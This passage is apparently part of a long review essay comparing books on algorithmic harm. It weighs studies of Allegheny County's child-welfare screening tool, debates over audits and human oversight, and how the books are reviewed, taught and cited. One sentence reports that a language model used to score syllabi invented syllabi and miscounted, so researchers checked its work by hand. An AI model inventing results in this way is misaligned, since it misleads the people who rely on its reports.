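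A later study with a longer series of data found a better result for the county. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the racial gap in 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, before and after the county introduced the tool. Referrals involving a Black child had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and that gap fell by 3.3 points. Among referrals with similar allegations and the same score, a gap of 6.4 points fell by 3.1. The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half, measured against a comparison group of reports that the law always requires the county to investigate. That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

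Two of the three authors built the AFST, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data consultancy. In their yearly figures, the overall screening gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, but the narrowing among high-scoring referrals lasted. Still, they ask how staff with the score compare with staff without it, which is the more useful question for a county deciding whether to keep its tool.

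How the gap narrowed matters for the dispute over class. Cases in which staff dismissed a referral but the child was removed within six months became 22 percent rarer for white families and 11 percent rarer for Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool brought more high-risk white families into investigations. High scores depend heavily on public records, so many of those families were probably poor. The change is a gain in fairness if measured by race alone, but Eubanks could see it as an expansion of the digital poorhouse. Some of the children presumably needed protection.

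Studies elsewhere give little support to the fear that risk scores generally widen racial gaps. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found no evidence that they did so in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), another field experiment, found that access to a score reduced the gap among low-risk children, but Black children made up only 4 percent of the children in contact with that agency. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covered 121 counties in eight states, where agencies used scores during investigations, and found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent, mainly among Black, Hispanic and low-risk children.

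Neither class nor race accounts for everything. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which racial gaps shrink, and sometimes reverse, once researchers control for income. They also cite a Michigan finding that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. On this evidence, Eubanks is right about how families get into the records, and Noble and Benjamin are right that race still matters among families already there. Investigation rates broken down by both race and income would settle more, but the county has little data on families who pay for their own services. In 2022, Dalton's department was considering adding private insurance data, which would help.

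### A faulty model or a faulty purpose

The authors' remedies differ more than their diagnoses. Eubanks borrows O'Neil's line that models are opinions in a *Wired* article quoted by WITF (2021), a Pennsylvania public broadcaster. As a remedy, O'Neil wants auditors to test models for harm, which assumes that a corrected model may be worth keeping. Noble wants governments to regulate search companies and support public alternatives. Broussard would keep computers away from tasks they do badly. Benjamin looks to "abolitionist tools", technologies designed to dismantle racial hierarchy rather than manage it more evenly. Eubanks asks whether a system increases poor people's self-determination and whether the public would tolerate it if officials aimed it at people who aren't poor, and a tool could pass O'Neil's audit but fail both of these tests.

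The case for repair is stronger than it was in 2018, because auditors have found faults that could be fixed with almost no loss of predictive performance. When the ACLU's researchers rebuilt the model without juvenile-probation records, the area under the curve, the developers' own measure of performance, fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. Among families with a probation record, the share labelled high-risk fell by over 10 percent. When the researchers also removed behavioural-health records and every variable that records whether someone has *ever* been in some system, the area under the curve still fell by less than one percentage point. If two models predict almost equally well, the county can choose the one that leaves out old juvenile-probation cases.

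But the result of an audit depends on what the auditor measures. When the ACLU's researchers compared individual children, most scores went to similar shares of Black and non-Black children. Staff, however, see one result per household, based on the highest score. By that measure, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of the others were rated high-risk, and the number of children in the household does not explain the difference. In the ACLU's example, a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family is rated high-risk. The developers mostly reported the tool's performance for individual children, where it looks best. O'Neil's remedy therefore works only if the auditor tests the system as staff use it.

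Critics of a model's purpose would object to it even if it passed its tests, because error rates don't measure whether a family experienced an investigation as help or as a threat. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat an investigation as a false alarm if no child goes into foster care within six months. Such false alarms became rarer overall but more common among families with the highest scores. They suggest that these families may have received useful services at home, but they did not measure whether the families were better off. The same problem arises in the Northampton trial, where access to the score increased foster-care placements among the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. A child-protection official would call that better targeting. Somebody who thinks the agency already separates too many poor families would object to the additional placements,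 and might add that reports could fall simply because neighbours have less to report once a child has left home.

*Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the technology-policy organisation CDT, agrees with the critics at least that the first question is whether to use an algorithm at all. It recommends considering whether one is appropriate as the most effective way to limit harm. Some governments have decided against using one. New Zealand dropped a plan by the people who later developed the AFST to predict which children would suffer confirmed abuse by the age of five, after it emerged that the minister had objected, "These are children, not lab rats." California abandoned a proposed screening tool, partly over its possible effects on racial equity.

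The drawback of refusing a tool is that it leaves the old system in place. The county's own analysis found that before the AFST, staff dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. Those labels come from a risk model, so the figures don't prove that the staff were wrong, but they suggest that decisions varied a good deal. Eubanks's questions don't help us judge whether a rejected tool would have made worse decisions than the staff it was meant to help.

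Many officials prefer the middle course of having a person check the model. Evidence from Allegheny County, where a technical fault sometimes displayed wrong scores for more than two years, gives this some support. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They also did not find that staff's willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have compounded past injustice.

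Staff who check an algorithm's scores can also carry on as before. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The agency randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 after their first discussion. When the score matched their view, they moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained it away, saying that it gave too much weight to old history, for example, or could not take account of a recent divorce. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both towards more intervention, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall.

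The tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. They found it not very useful rather than objecting to it on principle, which is closer to Broussard's complaint than to Eubanks's. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a high score sets a default of investigation, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effects among the referrals subject to that default. Much of the tool's effect there therefore seems to come from a rule that officials added and could change without altering the model. Scores can also influence decisions without a default, since supervisors in Northampton County changed their decisions when they received a score alongside the usual records.

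Better evidence on whether investigations help children would narrow the dispute over purpose. Rittenhouse and other colleagues are studying children close to the score at which Allegheny County investigates by default. Families just above and just below that score should be similar, so if more of those above it are investigated, later differences between the two groups can show what the investigations did. If they helped, critics would have to explain why the county should do fewer of them, and if they did harm, a more accurate model would only lead to that harm more reliably. Adding private insurance records would test Eubanks's second question by showing whether better-off families tolerated the same scrutiny.

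### Companies or the state

Noble's main target is a company and Eubanks's is the state, while O'Neil and Benjamin take cases from both. An injured person's options depend on which one caused the harm. Someone misrepresented by a search engine can complain, publicise the result or press for regulation, but has no vote in the company and no general right to inspect its ranking code. A child welfare agency can ask a court to take a child away from a parent under investigation, but the parent can, in principle, turn to a lawyer, a judge, elected officials and civil-rights law.

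Noble concentrates on companies because of their reach. Google handled most searches, and no county official could correct what it showed the rest of the world. Laws can restrain companies, as Google's filtering of neo-Nazi pages in Germany and France showed, but legislators have to pass them first. Eubanks concentrates on government because it can coerce people. A mother in Pittsburgh cannot choose another child-protection agency the way she can choose another search engine. In objecting to "low rights environments", Eubanks is also demanding that governments honour duties they already have.

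The AFST's later history partly supports the idea that outsiders can get more information from a public body than from a company. The county gave case data to the ACLU and to Carnegie Mellon, whose file it corrected. Noble got nothing comparable from Google. But in early 2023 the ACLU twice asked the county to comment on its findings, and had received no comment by publication. Families got much less information. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that a judge had once demanded a family's score and the county had resisted, saying that it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton opposed giving parents their scores because she feared that they might stop seeking services. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, thought it unethical to withhold them.

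Civil-rights law offers another route. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was examining the AFST over possible discrimination against families with disabilities, after several formal complaints. The ACLU's findings on behavioural-health records are relevant to the same concern. But federal discrimination law covers disability and race far better than it covers poverty, so the harm Eubanks cares about most is the hardest to challenge directly in court. A lawyer for a poor family may have to sue on other grounds, such as disability or race.

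The line between company and state is also not always clear. Indiana hired IBM, and Allegheny County hired university researchers, who made choices that look a lot like policy. The ACLU quotes a footnote in which the developers said they chose the threshold for selecting variables by trial and error and called it "rather arbitrary". That threshold could determine whether a psychiatric diagnosis counted against a family. American law often requires agencies to justify their decisions and lets courts strike down those that are "arbitrary and capricious". A statistician's rough cut-off is not automatically unlawful under that standard, but if a county employee had written the same rule into a policy manual, someone would probably have had to defend it in public.

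Eubanks chose the better target here, because the county remains accountable for a tool no matter who builds it. It is less certain that the county is accountable to the families themselves. A court order giving parents their scores, or a civil-rights finding that forced a change in the model, would be much better evidence of that than another data set for researchers.

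## How the books are reviewed, taught and cited together

Many readers learn about the five books from a review, film, reading list or footnote that covers several of them at once. Anyone who groups the books has to say what they have in common, and the easiest answer is bias, which is not quite Eubanks's subject. Her subject is what public agencies do to poor people, which some of these groupings convey clearly and others leave out.

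### The joint reviews

Benjamin's book came out in 2019, so no review from 2018 could cover all five. Reviewers who paired the new books in 2018 also tended to leave out O'Neil's, which was already two years old.

Fine reviewed Noble and Eubanks for the *Financial Times* in March 2018, under a subheading about technology hurting "minorities and the poor", the subjects of Noble's and Eubanks's books respectively. She thinks both authors ask who benefits from digital tools, reject what Eubanks calls the "fantasy" that an algorithm can undo institutions built over centuries, and want the people who design and use such tools to have training in ethics. Of these themes, ethics training suits Eubanks's book least, since the officials she met in Pittsburgh already meant well. Noble's version is that technology companies should hire more people educated in the humanities, but Fine suspects that more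 diverse leadership would achieve more.

When Fine discusses Eubanks alone, she illustrates the argument about class with Eubanks's comparison to Los Angeles homeowners. They also get government help, through mortgage tax deductions, but don't have their personal information opened to the police without a warrant in return.

Jenny Davis's *Algorithms Everywhere* (Cyborgology, 2018) adds a third book, Taina Bucher's *If…Then*, which is about platforms such as Facebook. Davis chose the three to show the state of the field in social science. In her view, they all treat algorithms as products of values and politics that could have been different. In her account, Noble covers how algorithms sort information, Bucher covers how platforms shape social life, and Eubanks covers "contentious class dynamics". Davis also links Noble and Eubanks more closely than Fine does. Noble worries that algorithms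 are replacing public debate about who gets mortgages, insurance and schooling, and Davis presents Eubanks's three cases as examples of this happening.

Davis calls *Automating Inequality* one of the most rigorously researched books she has read, and notes that Eubanks hired a fact-checker. The praise is mostly deserved, but the fact-checker apparently missed that the book misreads the accuracy figure for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST).

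In American Scientist, Marie Hicks reviewed Broussard and Noble together and mentioned Eubanks in one sentence, in a list of other recent titles, as showing why automated decisions widen the gulf between rich and poor. Hicks credits Broussard with explaining where the faith in technology came from. During the Cold War, American governments funded computing research with little scrutiny, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said he didn't have to write a grant proposal until three decades into his career. Hicks sees Noble's distinctive contribution as her use of intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for the way race overlaps with other kinds of oppression. Hicks thinks the two agree that digital systems built on old racist and sexist categories worsen the harm rather than merely continue it. Hicks also groups them as "women technologists of color"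 whose critique is especially urgent.

The New Republic's *The Injustice of Algorithms*, written shortly before Eubanks's book came out, gives the best account of what sets the book apart. The reviewer read it alongside Sara Wachter-Boettcher's *Technically Wrong*, on design failures at consumer technology companies, and thought Eubanks succeeded by "almost entirely ignoring" those companies. Wachter-Boettcher had praised Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, for changing its crime-report form to discourage racist posts, and the reviewer objected that the problem persisted. Users can at least leave Nextdoor, but the reviewer argued more broadly that quitting Facebook would remove only a small part of technological systems' influence over anyone's life, because so many of those systems belong to governments and lenders.

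### Coded Bias

Four of the five authors appear in *Coded Bias*, a documentary by Shalini Kantayya that premiered at Sundance in January 2020. The film's official cast page lists O'Neil, Broussard, Eubanks and Noble, but not Benjamin. Benjamin is also missing from the longer list of participants in the Women's Media Center article *‘Coded Bias’ Shows How Women Are Leading a Civil Rights Movement*, which wrongly gives the title of Broussard's book as *Artificial Intelligence*. Kantayya, who like Hicks grouped authors as well as arguments, told the Women's Media Center that she had not set out to make a film mostly about women, but that her research kept leading her back to them.

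The film's main figure is Joy Buolamwini, who as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that face-tracking software could not detect her until she put on a white mask. Much of the film is about facial recognition. In Brooklyn, tenants of a mostly Black apartment complex fight their landlord's plan to replace keys with face scans. The landlord had no such plan for its mostly white buildings. In London, campaigners confront police who stop people on the street because a camera van has matched their faces to a list.

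None of this is about welfare offices, but the film does include Eubanks's argument. Shelby's *Documentary Review* (2021), written for a society of scholars who study science and technology, reports the film's point that the most punitive and invasive tools reach poor and working-class families first. Eubanks explains on screen that if the tools work where people expect few rights, "then they use them elsewhere". This is the book's argument about "low rights environments", with more weight on what happens to everybody else. The emphasis makes sense for a television audience, most of whom have never applied for food stamps. The book gives far more space to the families than to this warning.

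### In the classroom

Shelby recommends the film for teaching, and teachers have come closest to treating the five books as a set. Edwards and Snyder's *Algorithms and Social Justice*, a Lehigh University course shared between women's studies and industrial engineering, lists all five among its ten main books, though the readings change from year to year. Von Eschenbach's *Fundamentals of Technology Ethics and Society*, at the University of Notre Dame, also includes all five. The syllabus is undated, but its ban on ChatGPT dates it to about 2023 or later. Computer science students at Grinnell College read O'Neil and Eubanks in September 2023. Weichert (2026) assigns parts of three of the books in *Computer Ethics*, a University of Washington course, and an artificial intelligence course at Wellesley College in autumn 2026 lists three as additional resources.

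| Course | O'Neil | Noble | Eubanks | Broussard | Benjamin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehigh, undated | main book | main book | main book | main book | main book |
| Notre Dame, about 2023 or later | introduction, chapters 1 and 5 | podcast | introduction, chapters 1 and 5 | chapter 8 | introduction |
| Grinnell, September 2023 | chapters 3 and 5 | none | chapter 3 | none | none |
| Washington, winter 2026 | a 2014 essay | none | introduction | chapters 1, 4 and 12 | introduction, to page 16 |
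| Wellesley, autumn 2026 | additional | additional | none | none | additional |

In a week on "Bias and Discrimination", von Eschenbach assigns O'Neil and Eubanks for one class and Noble and Benjamin for the next. The split almost exactly matches the divide between class and race. He may only have been dividing up the reading, but students who do the reading for both days will encounter the disagreement even if nobody points it out.

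Which chapters a course assigns matters more than how many of the books it assigns. The Notre Dame class reads Eubanks's first chapter, on the history of the poorhouse, and her fifth, which makes the general argument about the digital poorhouse, but not the three cases that support her thesis. Grinnell assigned the Los Angeles chapter without the history. None of the courses that list chapters assigns the one on Allegheny County, the case that later researchers have learned the most about.

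On the day Grinnell's students read O'Neil on policing and the courts, they also read an opposing view from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks algorithms can correct human biases. Notre Dame assigned Broussard's eighth chapter, which is now dated because it argues that cars won't drive themselves.

At Washington, Weichert uses Eubanks's thirteen-page introduction for a session on governance. The syllabus recommends it as an account of what "poorly designed decision systems" do to people, particularly poor and working-class people. That description keeps Eubanks's attention to social class, but "poorly designed" implies that better design would solve the problem, while Eubanks also objects to systems that do exactly what their designers wanted. For the same session, students read 36 pages of David Robinson's *Voices in the Code*, which includes a case study of how to govern the allocation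 of kidney transplants, so the session as a whole leans towards fixing such systems.

The Lehigh course outline has sessions on predictive policing, reoffending models, search engines and college rankings, but no heading for welfare or public services. The Wellesley course leaves out Eubanks but includes Sarah Brayne's *Predict and Surveil*, a study of police data. Policing seems to be the standard example of government use of algorithms in these courses, which suits O'Neil's and Benjamin's books better than Eubanks's.

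O'Neil's short cases from many fields are also easier to spread over a term. *Integrating data science ethics into an undergraduate major* (Baumer, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes a final-year course at Smith College that spent every other class in the first half of the semester on her book. The students had mostly been too young to understand the 2008 financial crisis, and for many of them the book was a first chance to do so as adults. The teachers still thought the students needed more structured readings, and added professional guidelines.

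A handful of courses can show how teachers use the books, but not how often. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2019), presented at a computing education conference in 2020, is the largest relevant survey. It uses 115 syllabi from university technology-ethics courses to describe the courses' content and goals. It doesn't measure the popularity of particular books, and Benjamin's had only just come out at the time.

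In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) collected 24 syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 American institutions and used a language model to score how well each dealt with justice. The model was bad at counting and at one point invented syllabi, so the researchers checked its counts by hand. *Weapons of Math Destruction* was the most common main reading, in four courses, followed by the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* in three and Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* in two.

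Neither Eubanks's book nor the other three made that short list, but it includes only main texts, so courses that assign just a chapter or two of a book would not appear. The sample also came largely from web searches and public repositories. Four courses out of 24 is therefore weak evidence that O'Neil's book is taught most, and no evidence of how the others rank.

No dated, reliable count of citations, sales or syllabus appearances seems to cover all five books. The *Coded Bias* cast page calls Noble's book best-selling but gives no sales figure.

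### Citations

Scholarly papers show more directly what happens to Eubanks's claim about class, through the sentences they cite her book to support. The books are cited in some unexpected places. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), for example, is about teaching ethics in the most mathematical part of computer science, and its bibliography includes both Eubanks and O'Neil.

*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (Parkes and Vohra 2019) reports on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and others. It cites O'Neil, Broussard and Noble together as "general interest books" that brought worries about unfair algorithms to the public. It cites Eubanks separately, a paragraph earlier, as evidence that agencies use prediction algorithms to allocate public services. A later footnote also uses Noble's book as evidence, listing it among existing work on bias in search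 engines. The sentence that cites Eubanks on public services does not mention poor people. The report also cites her for the use of facial recognition, which is not a main subject of her book.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, argue that debates about rights for robots draw attention away from the harm that algorithms already do to people. They cite O'Neil, Eubanks and Benjamin together in a single bracket several times. The first citation supports the claim that AI systems in hiring, credit, policing, health care and welfare amplify inequality. A later one supports a list of high-stakes fields that omits welfare and adds "finance, and security". The paper's detailed cases are a court risk score, which concerns race, and Amazon's recruiting software, which concerns gender. Eubanks's claim has become a general point about bias that any of the three books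 would support equally well.

A third possibility is that a later work keeps the argument about class but doesn't credit Eubanks. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law article that she reposted in 2026, reports that "at least one author, Cathy O'Neil," has argued that algorithms fall hardest on the poor. Eubanks had also argued this by 2019. The attribution to O'Neil is fair, but her version, as Katyal quotes it, is about employers and schools and leaves out welfare agencies.

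Moon and Guha (2026) represent Eubanks's claim accurately in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. They cite her, with others, for the point that public systems differ from private ones because agencies often apply them to the most vulnerable people, whom the state also tries to control. They cite her again on how categories that look neutral can track poverty or race. They cite Benjamin alongside her for the broader point that people in the same risk category differ by race, gender and income.

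They then build a mathematical model of a problem Eubanks described in Los Angeles, where a score ranks people for housing that mostly doesn't exist. In the model, an agency serves categories in order of priority and draws lots within the first one it cannot serve in full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people need homes, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and that the top category holds 15 people from A and 5 from B. With 60 homes, the agency houses those 20 people and draws lots among the other 80 for the remaining 40 homes. On average, it houses 65 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B. With only 10 homes, it draws lots within the top category and houses, on average, 15 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B.

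The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases. But members of group A were about 1.2 times as likely as members of group B to get a home in the first case and three times as likely in the second, even though the agency treated everyone in the same category alike. Moon and Guha show that this ratio can grow without limit as resources become scarce, and argue that such a system can make people feel the inequality more sharply. Building more homes would lower the ratio without changing the score. The lawyer who called homelessness a carpentry problem had told Eubanks roughly the same thing.
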